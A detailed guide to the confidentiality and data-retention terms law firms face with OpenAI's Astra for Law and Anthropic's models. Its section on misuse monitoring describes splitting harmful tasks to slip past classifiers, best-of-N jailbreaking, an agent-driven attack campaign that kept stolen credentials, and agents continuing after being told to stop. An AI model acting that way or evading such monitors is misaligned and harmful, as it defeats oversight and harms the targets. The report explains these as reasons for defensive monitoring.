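# Confidentiality controls for client work in OpenAI's Astra for Law

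## What OpenAI offered law firms, and the duties at stake

Astra for Law is a configuration of GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from the US company OpenAI, for legal research, analysis and drafting. OpenAI announced it on 17 September 2026 for law firms and for the software companies that sell to them. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) described the launch as part of an ongoing competition for the legal market. When lawyers type in questions about a client's affairs or upload the client's documents, they send that text outside the firm to a service that OpenAI operates. Lawyers have a duty to keep confidential nearly everything they learn on a client's matter, so a firm has to know what OpenAI may do with the text.

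OpenAI advertised "legal-grade controls for confidential client work" in its launch announcement, *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026). "Legal-grade" is a marketing term, and no court or bar regulator certifies software to such a grade. The controls vary considerably in what they cover and how finished they are.

### The product and who could use it

Astra for Law is the existing GPT-6 Astra model with a searchable index of legal sources and instructions on how to carry out legal analysis, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*. The index covers US case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions across more than 230 million web addresses, and OpenAI adds sources daily. Taylor (2026), in *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law*, reports that the configuration also helps lawyers analyse a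 client's facts, develop arguments and find strong counterarguments, and that firms can build it around their own precedents and methods.

Some firms had already started on this kind of work with OpenAI's engineers. Sullivan & Cromwell has an agreement analyser that draws on the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents when reviewing a new deal. Ropes & Gray worked on deal diligence, the investigation of a company before someone buys it. Both firms built on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's hosted workspace for organisations, where staff use ChatGPT under an administrator's settings. Confidentiality matters more in uses like these because a lawyer who runs a draft merger agreement through an analyser discloses the deal's terms, which is far more than they would reveal by asking for the limitation period for fraud in Delaware.

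At launch, Astra for Law was available only in the United States, and only to eligible law firms admitted through OpenAI's Trusted Access Program. Taylor reported that OpenAI expected to add other countries soon. Firms used the product in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it appeared in the list of models as GPT-6 Astra Law. A version for the API, which lets a firm's or vendor's own software send requests to OpenAI's models, was to follow under the name gpt-6-astra-law. OpenAI said that two customers, the legal AI companies Harvey and Legora, "will be able to build on" it, but gave no date or price. The launch also included 26 plugins from legal software vendors, though the announcement named only four of them, as Ambrogi (2026) pointed out in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*.

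Two months later, on 17 November 2026, OpenAI released an updated version of Astra for Law and let every ChatGPT Enterprise customer request access (*Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, 2026). These customers include corporate legal departments as well as law firms. An Enterprise contract alone does not give a firm access, because OpenAI must first approve the request.

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the API version has opened since then. Harvey's use of OpenAI's technology does not show that it has. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a customer story from 23 September, describes Harvey drafting documents with GPT-6 Astra through the API. That is the general model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* had listed as available in the API before the legal version existed. When a vendor tells a firm that its product "runs on Astra",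 the firm should ask whether that means gpt-6-astra or gpt-6-astra-law, and what data terms apply.

### The confidentiality commitments

Riley's report of the launch gives OpenAI's commitments in two sentences. The table keeps that wording and sorts the commitments by how much a firm could rely on them at the time.

| Commitment, in Riley's words | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT Enterprise usage is excluded from human review by default" | ChatGPT Enterprise | Available |
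| "zero data retention on the API" | API | Conditional, "for eligible firms" |
| "governance design for information permissions, ethical walls and client instructions" | Joint work with the law firm Latham & Watkins | Still in design |

This is a reporter's wording of what OpenAI promised, and a firm's contract with OpenAI will determine what the firm can enforce. Several of the words still need careful reading.

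Human review means that a provider's employees or contractors read customer content, which includes the prompts, files and responses that pass through the service. The phrase "by default" doesn't specify who can change the default or when OpenAI may depart from it. Riley's sentence opens with "for eligible firms", which may apply to the promise about human review as well as the one about retention. The table uses the narrower reading, in which the phrase applies only to retention and any ChatGPT Enterprise customer gets the exclusion from human review. A firm that depends on that exclusion would want OpenAI to confirm it in writing.

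Zero data retention (ZDR) is an API setting that keeps customer content out of OpenAI's monitoring logs and stops eligible parts of the API from storing it, with listed exceptions. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use it. The third-party data sheet *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) already listed ZDR for the general model on 8 September, nine days before the legal launch, as available on request with the same approval. OpenAI therefore seems to have carried an existing option over to a new product. The launch coverage does not show that law firms get easier approval or broader terms than other customers.

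The Latham & Watkins work differs from the other commitments because it concerns who inside a firm may see what. At launch it was a collaboration, not a feature that administrators could switch on.

The bigger problem is that OpenAI's promises depended on how firms accessed the product. OpenAI promised zero data retention (ZDR) for the API, but firms got Astra for Law through ChatGPT and Codex, where the stated promise was exclusion from human review. A partner who saw "zero data retention" in the coverage and told a client that OpenAI would keep nothing would have been describing a version the firm could not yet use. The November change did not fix this, because it added customers through ChatGPT Enterprise, where the relevant promise is again the one about human review. Codex is less clear, because OpenAI offered the product there but the reported promise names only ChatGPT Enterprise.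 Codex use under an Enterprise account may count as Enterprise use, but a firm would need to confirm that with OpenAI before entering client documents.

### Two teams and one target

To distinguish the promises, suppose a law firm is advising a bidder on a secret offer to buy a manufacturer. The bidder plans to open at $32 a share, and a paper for its board records that it would go as high as $40.

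Another team at the same firm advises a client that wants to buy the manufacturer's best factory and would do better if the bid failed. Both clients have agreed to let the firm act for the other, on condition that an ethical wall separates the teams. An ethical wall keeps people on one matter from information about another through separate files, separate staff, and a rule against discussing the matters across teams. Nobody has mentioned AI to either client.

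Both teams use Astra for Law in the firm's only ChatGPT Enterprise workspace. The firm also wants to build its own diligence tool on the API. An associate on the bidder's team uploads the board paper and asks for a first draft of the offer letter.

### Training, retention and human review

OpenAI could now do three things with the board paper that matter to the bidder. It could train a model on the paper, which means using the text to adjust the model's internal parameters, and the information might then appear in an answer to somebody else. It could retain a copy after returning the draft letter. It could also let people read the paper. Providers make separate promises about each of these, so a provider that truthfully promises not to do one may still do the others.

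OpenAI may store client data and allow staff to read it even if it promises not to train on it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra* data sheet, OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps abuse monitoring logs for 30 days. It uses these logs to detect misuse, and they may contain prompts and responses. ConductAtlas, a third-party summary of OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms, lists the same defaults and adds that authorised personnel may access customer conversations and API data for a closed list of purposes. If the associate had sent the board paper through the API on those general terms, OpenAI would not have trained a model on the figure of 40 dollars, but the paper could have stayed on its systems for 30 days, and authorised personnel could have opened it for one of the listed purposes.

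A promise that nobody will read the content also doesn't rule out storing it. IntuitionLabs' guide to ZDR for life-science companies describes an arrangement called "Eyes Off", which OpenAI offers to customers who have signed its healthcare addendum. These customers may send patient information to certain parts of the API even where OpenAI stores it, because OpenAI excludes the stored content from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Law firms have their own terms, which may differ. But the arrangement treats storage and reading as separate matters, and any holder of stored data would find it hard to avoid a similar legal exception. For the bidder, this means an unread copy of the board paper might still exist when an opponent in a later lawsuit looks for it.

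Zero retention goes furthest towards settling all of this, because data that was never stored can't be read later. But it may not cover every record a provider keeps. IARDC, the Illinois commission that registers and disciplines lawyers, considers a model in zero-retention mode generally more suitable for sensitive information, but cautions that providers are likely to keep abuse monitoring logs anyway, often for 30 days. Those logs may contain what users typed, and human moderators may review them. OpenAI's ZDR setting is supposed to cover the logs too, but the same phrase in another vendor's contract may cover only the model. Deletion also doesn't undo training. If a provider trained a model on the board paper and then deleted the file, it would have kept its promise about storage, but the model would still retain whatever it had learned.

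How much weight to give human review depends partly on what clients would mind. Many people assume that no other human is involved in their conversation with a chatbot. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. That is only an allegation, and it does not establish anything about Enterprise accounts. The bidder has a specific concern either way, because one contractor who read the board paper would know about an unannounced takeover and the price at which it would succeed.

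The promises on training, retention and human review cover only what OpenAI does, so they don't keep information from the firm's other team. If a lawyer acting for the factory buyer searches the shared workspace and finds the associate's chat, the 40-dollar figure has crossed the wall even though no one at OpenAI has handled it. Only permissions inside the workspace can prevent that, so the unfinished part of OpenAI's offer matters as much to this firm as the finished parts.

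### Confidentiality, privilege and work product

US law has three separate protections for client work, which cover different material and fail in different ways. Lawyers tend to use "confidential" and "privileged" almost interchangeably in conversation, and much discussion of AI tools does the same.

The duty of confidentiality, the broadest of the protections, forbids a lawyer to reveal information about a client's matter without authority. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most states base their rules of conduct, it covers all information relating to the representation, whatever its source. It applies at all times, whether or not there is a lawsuit, and a lawyer who breaks it may face discipline. In the example, it covers the board paper, the existence of the bid and the fact that the bidder has hired the firm. The client can release the lawyer from the duty by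 giving informed consent, which means agreeing after the lawyer has explained the risks and the alternatives.

Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer, made for legal advice, when a court, an opponent or an investigator demands them. If the bidder's chief executive emails the firm to ask whether the offer letter must mention the 40-dollar ceiling, the email is privileged and the bidder can refuse to hand it over. The privilege covers the communication but not the facts in it, so an opponent can still ask the chief executive under oath what the bidder was willing to pay. Privilege is also easier to lose than confidentiality, because a client who shares the communication with an outsider may waive the privilege.

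Now suppose the bidder's bank calls the firm to say that its loan offer lapses on 30 June. That date is confidential but not privileged. The bank is not the client and did not call for legal advice, so a court could order the firm to disclose what the bank said. The firm still must not volunteer it. If the factory buyer learned the date, that client could stall until July and let the bid collapse. An associate who types the date into Astra for Law has therefore put information there that the firm must protect even though it is not privileged.

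Work-product protection is a separate US rule that shields material prepared in anticipation of litigation from an opponent. If the bidder's team expects the manufacturer's board to sue, an associate's memo for the file on how to answer the claim qualifies even if the client never sees it. A court may still order the production of factual material if the opponent shows a substantial need for it and cannot get its equivalent without undue hardship. Courts protect the lawyer's opinions and strategy much more strongly. Most deal papers fall outside the rule because lawyers write them to close a transaction. These include the offer letter that the associate asked Astra for Law to draft, which will not be privileged either once the bidder sends it to the manufacturer. Until then, its contents are among the most sensitive information the firm holds.

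## Zero data retention: what the API keeps and what it does not

Zero data retention applies only to the API, so it does not cover the board paper that the associate uploaded to ChatGPT Enterprise. It matters for the diligence tool that the firm wants to build. Suppose the manufacturer agrees to talks and opens a data room, an online store of contracts, accounts and personnel records that a bidder's advisers may inspect before a deal. The bidder's team wants a tool that can read all of these documents and answer questions about them.

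OpenAI's developer guide to data controls lists storage rules by endpoint, an API address for one kind of task, such as answering a prompt or storing a file. As of 23 November 2026, the guide had no separate entry for gpt-6-astra-law. Its general rules would cover the legal version only if OpenAI releases it on the same endpoints and terms, so a firm should ask OpenAI to confirm this before building on it.

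### A request under the default settings

An associate asks the tool whether a supply contract lets the supplier terminate if the manufacturer changes ownership. The firm's software sends the question, the contract and some standing instructions to OpenAI's Responses endpoint in one request. OpenAI's servers decrypt the request, run the model and return the answer. On default settings, OpenAI may then hold client material in two places for weeks.

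The 30-day abuse monitoring log may hold the contract, the question and the answer, along with labels that automated classifiers have attached to them. OpenAI can keep the log longer if the law requires, for instance if a court orders OpenAI to preserve evidence, or if it reasonably needs the log to protect its services or someone else from harm.

The other is application state, which is response data that OpenAI stores so that the firm's software can fetch an answer again or continue from it. On the Responses endpoint, a parameter named "store" controls this. It is on by default, and when it is on, OpenAI keeps the response data for at least 30 days. Developers can easily miss this because the guide's summary table lists the application state for Responses as "None" and only the notes underneath mention the 30-day default. OpenAI normally keeps the log for no more than 30 days, but it can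 keep application state for longer, so a firm that promised its client deletion within 30 days would be promising too much. The chat completions endpoint, which does a similar job, has no such default.

### Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR

OpenAI offers two settings that reduce what it keeps. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes customer content from the abuse monitoring logs on every endpoint, except in rare cases involving images and files, but it does not affect application state. If the associate's request uses this setting and the developer has not set "store" to false, the supply contract stays out of the log, but OpenAI still keeps the response data for at least 30 days.

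ZDR treats the logs in the same way as Modified Abuse Monitoring. Under ZDR, OpenAI also treats "store" as false on the Responses and chat completions endpoints, even when the firm's software sets it to true. OpenAI describes no other change to how endpoints behave. A developer who always sets "store" to false under Modified Abuse Monitoring therefore gets close to the same result for an ordinary request, but ZDR does not rely on every developer remembering that setting.

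Both settings exclude customer content from the logs, but the logs also contain metadata derived from that content, such as the classifier labels, and the guide does not say that either setting removes this metadata. OpenAI may therefore keep a record that a request from the firm's account fell into some category of concern, without keeping the request's text. This would rarely matter to a deal team, but a criminal defence lawyer, whose prompts may describe a client's alleged offences in detail, has more reason to ask what the labels contain and how long OpenAI keeps them.

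According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not retain eligible customers' prompts or model responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. A footnote makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. The developer guide lists several more exceptions, some of which allow data to be kept for minutes and one for up to a day, so it is the better source for a firm describing zero data retention to a client.

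### Approval and settings

A customer applies for either setting through OpenAI's sales team and, if approved, must accept additional requirements. The customer is also responsible for keeping its users within OpenAI's usage policies and for meeting any legal duty to moderate or report content. OpenAI can later make a particular model ineligible for a particular customer after giving written notice.

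Unified Patents, which provides patent tools to its members and to lawyers, says OpenAI reviewed it individually and granted ZDR for its "approved use cases", and it names three products that benefit. Approval in those terms may not cover a tool the customer builds later, so a law firm that already has ZDR for one product should check before it adds a data-room reviewer. Unified Patents also uses Google's Gemini models, and to get an equivalent result there it had to turn off caching and avoid features that store prompts or responses. The features a customer uses also affect what is retained on OpenAI's API.

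Once OpenAI has approved a customer, a "Data Retention" tab appears in the organisation's settings. An administrator chooses ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for the whole organisation, and can then configure individual projects, which are subdivisions of the account. A project can inherit the organisation's choice, use either control explicitly, or be set to "None", which turns both controls off for that project. So the firm could truthfully tell the bidder that its organisation has ZDR while a developer tests the new tool on real contracts in a project set to "None", where the ordinary 30-day logs apply. Whoever checks the firm's setup needs to look at the project that the tool uses.

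A firm that buys its software from a vendor usually can't check the retention setting itself. As IARDC points out, when a lawyer's application reaches the model through an API, the application provider controls that setting. The lawyer has to ask the vendor which setting applies, and preferably get the answer into the contract.

### Which endpoints qualify

ZDR works only on eligible endpoints. The table covers the ones a legal tool is most likely to use and shows the application state OpenAI keeps for them under default settings.

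| Endpoint | Likely use in a legal tool | Application state by default | Eligible for ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Questions, drafting, document analysis | At least 30 days unless "store" is false | Yes |
| Chat completions | Much the same | None, with short-lived exceptions | Yes |
| Embeddings | Preparing documents for search | None | Yes |
| Audio transcriptions | Turning recorded interviews into text | None | Yes |
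| Files | Uploading documents for repeated use | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Vector stores | Searching documents that OpenAI hosts | Until 30 days after the customer deletes it | No |
| Conversations | Keeping a long exchange together | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Batches | Sending many requests as one job | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Agents | Long tasks in several steps | Until the customer deletes it | No |

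OpenAI warns that the ineligible endpoints may store application state even with ZDR enabled, and nothing in the guide suggests that the API refuses requests to them. A developer who uploads the manufacturer's contracts through the files endpoint from a ZDR project should expect OpenAI to keep them. The five ineligible endpoints in the table also save developers the most work, because OpenAI stores documents, search indexes and past exchanges for them.

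### What OpenAI may keep on eligible endpoints

Some storage remains even when the firm uses only eligible endpoints. The exception that affects the most requests is the prompt cache, which OpenAI switches on by default. When a model reads a contract, it calculates many intermediate numbers that let it refer back to earlier passages while it writes. OpenAI may store these numbers, encrypted, on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours and reuse them if the next request begins with the same text. OpenAI says that the cache holds only these numbers, not the words of the prompt, and that it does not share the cache between organisations. The firm can't clear the numbers manually, and because they come from the client's text, a cautious firm would treat them as client information until they expire.

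Developers can avoid the cache on GPT-5.6 and later models, including GPT-6 Astra, by setting caching to "explicit" mode and marking no passages. In this mode, OpenAI saves only the passages that the developer marks. A different setting lets developers choose a cache lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, but this is a minimum for pricing purposes. OpenAI may keep the data for longer, so choosing 30 minutes does not shorten the 24-hour limit.

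Going without the cache is more expensive. By OpenAI's figures for most of these models, processing the same long opening text in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once if the cache works every time, and ten times as much without the cache. If a tool asks dozens of questions about the same lease, the firm may decide that it is acceptable for the cache to keep encrypted numbers for a day. The firm should make that decision deliberately and describe it accurately to the client.

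The cache raises a smaller problem inside the firm. OpenAI's guide to caching mentions "cache-hit probing", in which a user submits a text to check whether the system has seen it recently. In the running example, someone on the factory buyer's team with direct access to the API could in principle test whether a colleague had just processed a particular document. This is unlikely, because they would need the exact opening of the earlier request, including its instructions. Developers can make probing harder by giving each matter its own cache key, a label that separates groups of requests.

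A review of several hundred leases may run for minutes, and a dropped connection could lose the result. In background mode, the firm's software submits the job and checks back until the answer is ready. To allow this, OpenAI stores the response data on disk for roughly ten minutes, even for ZDR projects.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Background mode* said that the feature was not compatible with ZDR and that using it "breaks ZDR guarantees". The current guide gives the same ten-minute storage period but presents background requests from ZDR projects as an ordinary, supported use. Firms that based their client terms on the older wording may want to revisit them. If a firm promised no storage at all, it should run long jobs in the foreground or split them into shorter ones.

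Hosted containers are temporary computers on which the model can run code. Two tools, Code Interpreter and Hosted Shell, use them and may write client files to the container's disk. OpenAI deletes the data when the container expires or the customer deletes it. A deal team is most likely to use a container to analyze spreadsheets. When software attaches a spreadsheet to a request in the usual way, the API reads only about the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, and OpenAI's *File inputs* recommends Hosted Shell for detailed analysis. A firm that wants to keep the manufacturer's sales ledger out of a container can run the calculations on its own machines and send the model only the results.

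OpenAI scans every image and file for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, whatever the customer's retention setting. US law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind. This exception will almost never affect merger work, but it could affect firms that handle criminal defence, child protection or medical negligence, because their evidence may include pictures of children and the classifier may flag an innocent one. Such a firm could send only text to the tool.

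All these limits concern OpenAI's own systems, and if a request passes data to a third-party tool, that company's retention rules apply there.

### Two ways to build the data-room reviewer

The manufacturer's data room holds 12 gigabytes of documents. Before its advisers got access, the bidder signed a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer. Such agreements commonly require the recipient and its advisers to return or destroy the documents if the deal fails, so the firm needs to know where every copy is.

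In the first design, the firm keeps the documents. Its server extracts the text of each contract and splits it into passages. The software sends the passages to the embeddings endpoint, which returns a list of numbers representing each passage's meaning, and the firm saves the passages and numbers in its own database. When the associate asks which contracts would end if ownership changed, the software converts the question into numbers in the same way, finds the closest passages in the database, and sends them with the question to the Responses endpoint. The software runs the request in the foreground, marks nothing for caching, uses no hosted tools, and saves the answer on the firm's server.

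This design uses only two endpoints, both eligible for ZDR. OpenAI should hold no customer content from the request after it returns the answer, though it may still have usage records and other metadata. If the bidder walks away, the firm can destroy its copies without asking OpenAI to do anything.

Searching for the closest passages can miss a clause with unusual wording. For a complete review, the software can send every contract in full, either as extracted text or as a file inside the request. OpenAI limits the files in one request to a total of 50 megabytes, so 12 gigabytes of files would take at least 240 requests. This is slower and more expensive than a search, but zero data retention covers both equally.

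The second design is easier to build. The developer uploads the whole data room through the files endpoint, and OpenAI indexes it in a vector store. The model searches that index with File Search, a built-in tool that OpenAI's guide recommends for large files. The developer also uses the conversations endpoint so that the associate can return to earlier questions. The project has ZDR switched on, and the settings page looks the same as it does for the first design.

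OpenAI now has a copy of every document in the data room. Zero data retention keeps the content out of the abuse monitoring logs and stops the Responses endpoint from storing the answers, but it does not cover the uploaded files, the vector store that indexes them or the saved conversations. OpenAI keeps these until someone at the firm deletes them, so it keeps the vector store indefinitely if the developer has moved to another project and nobody remembers it. OpenAI removes a vector store 30 days after the customer deletes it. If the talks collapse and the firm deletes the vector store on 1 March, it remains on OpenAI's servers until 31 March.

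A firm that still prefers the second design can reduce the exposure by giving uploaded files an expiry date. Large customers can also use Enterprise Key Management, which encrypts application state with keys they manage through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Neither measure achieves zero retention, and the firm should not tell the bidder that it does. The difference between the designs is visible only in the code, so whoever answers the client's questions about retention needs to talk to whoever wrote the code.

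### Where OpenAI stores and processes the data

Some clients also care which country their data is in. With the data residency setting, OpenAI stores customer content in a chosen region. Storing content in a region is different from processing it there, which means running the model on computers in that region.

OpenAI offers both storage and processing for API data in the United States and Europe. In the United Arab Emirates, it offers both for only a few models, which do not include GPT-6 Astra. In Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it offers only storage. If a London firm selects the UK region, OpenAI can keep its stored files in Britain but may send each prompt abroad for processing and hold it there temporarily.

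Under zero data retention, a request to an eligible endpoint leaves almost nothing to store, so a promise to store data in Britain, for example, adds little. The client's text must still be processed, and in a storage-only region OpenAI does not promise to do that locally. A firm whose client has forbidden any transfer abroad therefore needs regional processing, which for GPT-6 Astra means the United States or Europe.

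To use a region outside the United States, a customer needs OpenAI's approval for ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or, in Europe, one of two related arrangements, and must sign a contract amendment on retention. The customer needs further approval to use the United Arab Emirates region, or to use images in any region outside the United States. Because the API converts PDF pages into images as well as text, a firm that plans to send scanned contracts should ask whether they require the image approval. OpenAI also charges 10 per cent more for regional service on models released since 5 March 2026, including GPT-6 Astra.

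Data residency covers customer content but not what OpenAI calls system data, such as billing records and usage statistics. System data also includes the schema for structured outputs, a template in which a developer names the fields that the model should fill in. OpenAI may store this schema outside the region, so developers can protect client information by using neutral field names instead of, for example, one that combines the bidder's name with "maximum price".

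Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with the right legal process can require a US provider to produce data it controls, even data stored in another country.

Data residency can affect a law firm's decision to expand access to AI tools. In a customer story dated 1 September, OpenAI (2026) describes how the Australian corporate firm Gilbert + Tobin introduced ChatGPT Enterprise to operations staff, then to marketing, finance, recruitment and parts of the legal practice. The firm told staff which tasks it had approved and what information they could enter, and it assessed the contract, role-based access and administrative controls. Moving to an environment with Australian data residency then gave it "greater confidence to expand access" while meeting its own requirements and its clients' expectations. By June 2026, 87 per cent of the accounts it had enabled were in active use.

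The story is OpenAI's own marketing, and it covers ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, not ZDR. Gilbert + Tobin's lawyers used ChatGPT for the operational side of their jobs rather than the firm's most sensitive work, and the firm supported its specifically legal workflows through approved platforms such as Harvey. The firm's experience is good evidence that data residency can help a cautious organisation adopt a tool, but weaker evidence that it makes the tool suitable for client documents.

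OpenAI's Australian data residency covered storage but not processing. On those terms, OpenAI would store the firm's saved chats and files in Australia but could run the model on them in another country. OpenAI began offering storage in Australia to new ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces in October 2025, according to dated updates in its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). In January 2026 it added processing within a region, but only for the United States and Europe. Its help page, *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, still listed Australia for storage only on 31 August 2026, the day before the Gilbert + Tobin story appeared. An October edition had added no processing there.

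Even in Europe and the United States, OpenAI's promise to process data within the region covers only the graphics processors that run the model. OpenAI may use ordinary processors elsewhere for other steps, such as extracting the text from an uploaded PDF or Word file. If a lawyer in Frankfurt uploads a contract to a workspace with both European settings switched on, the model processes it in Europe, but a computer outside Europe may already have extracted the text. A client who wants every step to stay in Europe would have to ask for more than OpenAI's standard terms provide.

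## How OpenAI checks for misuse without reading client material

Zero data retention makes some kinds of misuse hard for OpenAI to notice. Automated classifiers can check each API request, but once OpenAI has returned the answer, it has nothing left to compare with the next request. A user who splits a harmful task into 20 harmless-looking questions may get past classifiers that check each question separately.

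The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the same problem. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

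Finding patterns like these requires someone to keep the content for a while. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave different answers about who should keep it.

### Private Safety Processing, step by step

Private Safety Processing (PSP) is OpenAI's automated check for misuse across related requests. It is designed so that OpenAI staff do not see the content. OpenAI previewed it on 19 August 2026.

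Suppose the firm runs its data-room reviewer under ZDR with PSP. The request goes to the model as before, and the existing classifiers check it. Prompts and responses stay in storage the firm controls. OpenAI's automated system then analyses related interactions together for signs of misuse, such as repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) describes a monitoring agent that, once triggered, compares interactions across sessions.

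If the system finds a suspicious pattern, the firm gets the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. According to OpenAI, its staff do not get access to client content even when the system has flagged it. OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to take enforcement action, which the preview does not define. The firm can investigate the alert using its own records and can choose to send OpenAI relevant information to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

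The preview also described a second version, then still in development, in which OpenAI stores the content and the customer controls the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff have no copy of those keys. The monitoring software must still be able to read the text to analyse it, so the promise of confidentiality depends on keeping people out of a system that the software can access.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs software in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot look into. Remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates matter because a customer who has checked one version of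 the monitoring software has not checked its replacement. The talk covers the general approach, so a firm should ask which of these protections PSP uses and whether an independent auditor has tested them.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks PSP is feasible but hard to verify. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Gogia says that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

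For a law firm, that burden includes a new archive of client material. The firm designed its reviewer so that it could destroy every copy of the manufacturer's documents if the deal failed. Under ZDR with PSP, the monitoring store would also hold extracts from those documents, along with the lawyers' questions and material from other matters. Before promising prompt destruction, the firm needs to know how long PSP requires it to keep the content. It also has to decide who may access the store. If it buys the tool from a vendor, the vendor is probably OpenAI's customer, so "customer-controlled storage" would mean the vendor's storage.

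### How far the rollout has gone

In August OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By 23 November its developer guide listed ZDR with PSP among the API's data controls. In the guide, OpenAI refers customers to the white paper and separate setup instructions, and requires them to configure their own storage and meet other technical and operational conditions. It does not say there how many customers use PSP.

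The guide also doesn't specify who needs PSP. It still describes ordinary ZDR separately and doesn't name any model that requires the PSP version. A firm applying for ZDR should ask which version it will get, because only PSP requires the firm to build and secure a monitoring store.

### When OpenAI can keep content after all

OpenAI's developer guide describes two other arrangements with names that are easy to confuse with ZDR with PSP. Under both, client content can end up on OpenAI's systems.

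| Arrangement | Where the content is | Whether OpenAI's staff may read it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | No | The customer has approval and sets up the storage |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted abuse monitoring logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI makes a model ineligible for ordinary controls for that customer |
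| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | Yes, if flagged | OpenAI does the same because it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity" |

Private Retention is the new name for "Eyes Off", the arrangement OpenAI also offers to healthcare customers. The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies here too.

Before using either fallback, OpenAI must give the written notice required to withdraw a model from a customer's controls. It needs the severe-risk reason in the table to use Safety Retention, but the guide states no required reason for Private Retention. The guide sets no minimum notice period, so notice sent the evening before would seem to be enough. A firm could negotiate for 30 days' notice and the right to stop using the model without penalty. If a vendor holds the OpenAI account, the notice goes to the vendor,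 so the firm's contract should require the vendor to pass it on at once.

Advance notice gives the firm time to respond. The change applies to specified models, so the firm can switch the data-room reviewer to a model that still qualifies for ZDR, or stop sending client material until it has spoken to the client. If nobody reads the notice in the IT mailbox, lawyers will see no difference because the reviewer will keep working.

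Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep ordinary requests as well as suspicious ones. The guide's entry for the Decisions endpoint says that OpenAI may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review, and that the endpoint follows the same policy as Responses, which the firm's reviewer uses. The sample could include an ordinary question about a supply contract.

In the August preview, customers controlled the keys to content that OpenAI stored. The guide says that the Private Retention logs are encrypted and on OpenAI-managed infrastructure, but it doesn't say who holds the keys. OpenAI describes its separate Enterprise Key Management feature as covering application state, and these are monitoring logs, so that feature doesn't answer the question. The guide points to an appendix of the white paper for more information on Private Retention, and a firm should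 have its contract confirm who holds the keys.

Moving away from ZDR could also cause problems for a design that worked under it. The firm's reviewer uses the embeddings endpoint to prepare documents for search and the Responses endpoint to answer questions. Both endpoints qualify for ZDR, but only Responses also qualifies for Private Retention and Safety Retention. Because OpenAI withdraws eligibility model by model, the embedding model may keep its ZDR status when GPT-6 Astra loses it. The firm should confirm this before relying on it.

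Outside the United States, OpenAI accepts Private Retention or Safety Retention in place of ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring only in the European region. If OpenAI moved a London firm to Private Retention, the firm might no longer meet the conditions for keeping its data in Britain.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic began by keeping the content itself. On 9 June 2026 it started to require that prompts and responses be kept for at least 30 days for "covered models", its term for models capable enough to need extra safeguards. The rule applies on Anthropic's own platform and through cloud partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: three versions of Claude Fable, which is generally available, and three of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Most commercial customers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their data. Organisations with zero retention had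 to turn retention on in any workspace where they wanted to use the new models.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. If automated systems flag something for potential harm, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each viewing. Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work*, a June 2026 guide for lawyers, adds that regulated categories of data need approval from two people. It also says that safety review still applies to customers who hold their own encryption keys.

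According to the guide for lawyers, reviewers can reach only flagged content. Anthropic's other pages describe slightly broader access. The retention policy gives flagging as an example of when review can occur, and *Access Transparency* lists incident response as a second reason for access. A lawyer explaining the rule to a client should use the broader version.

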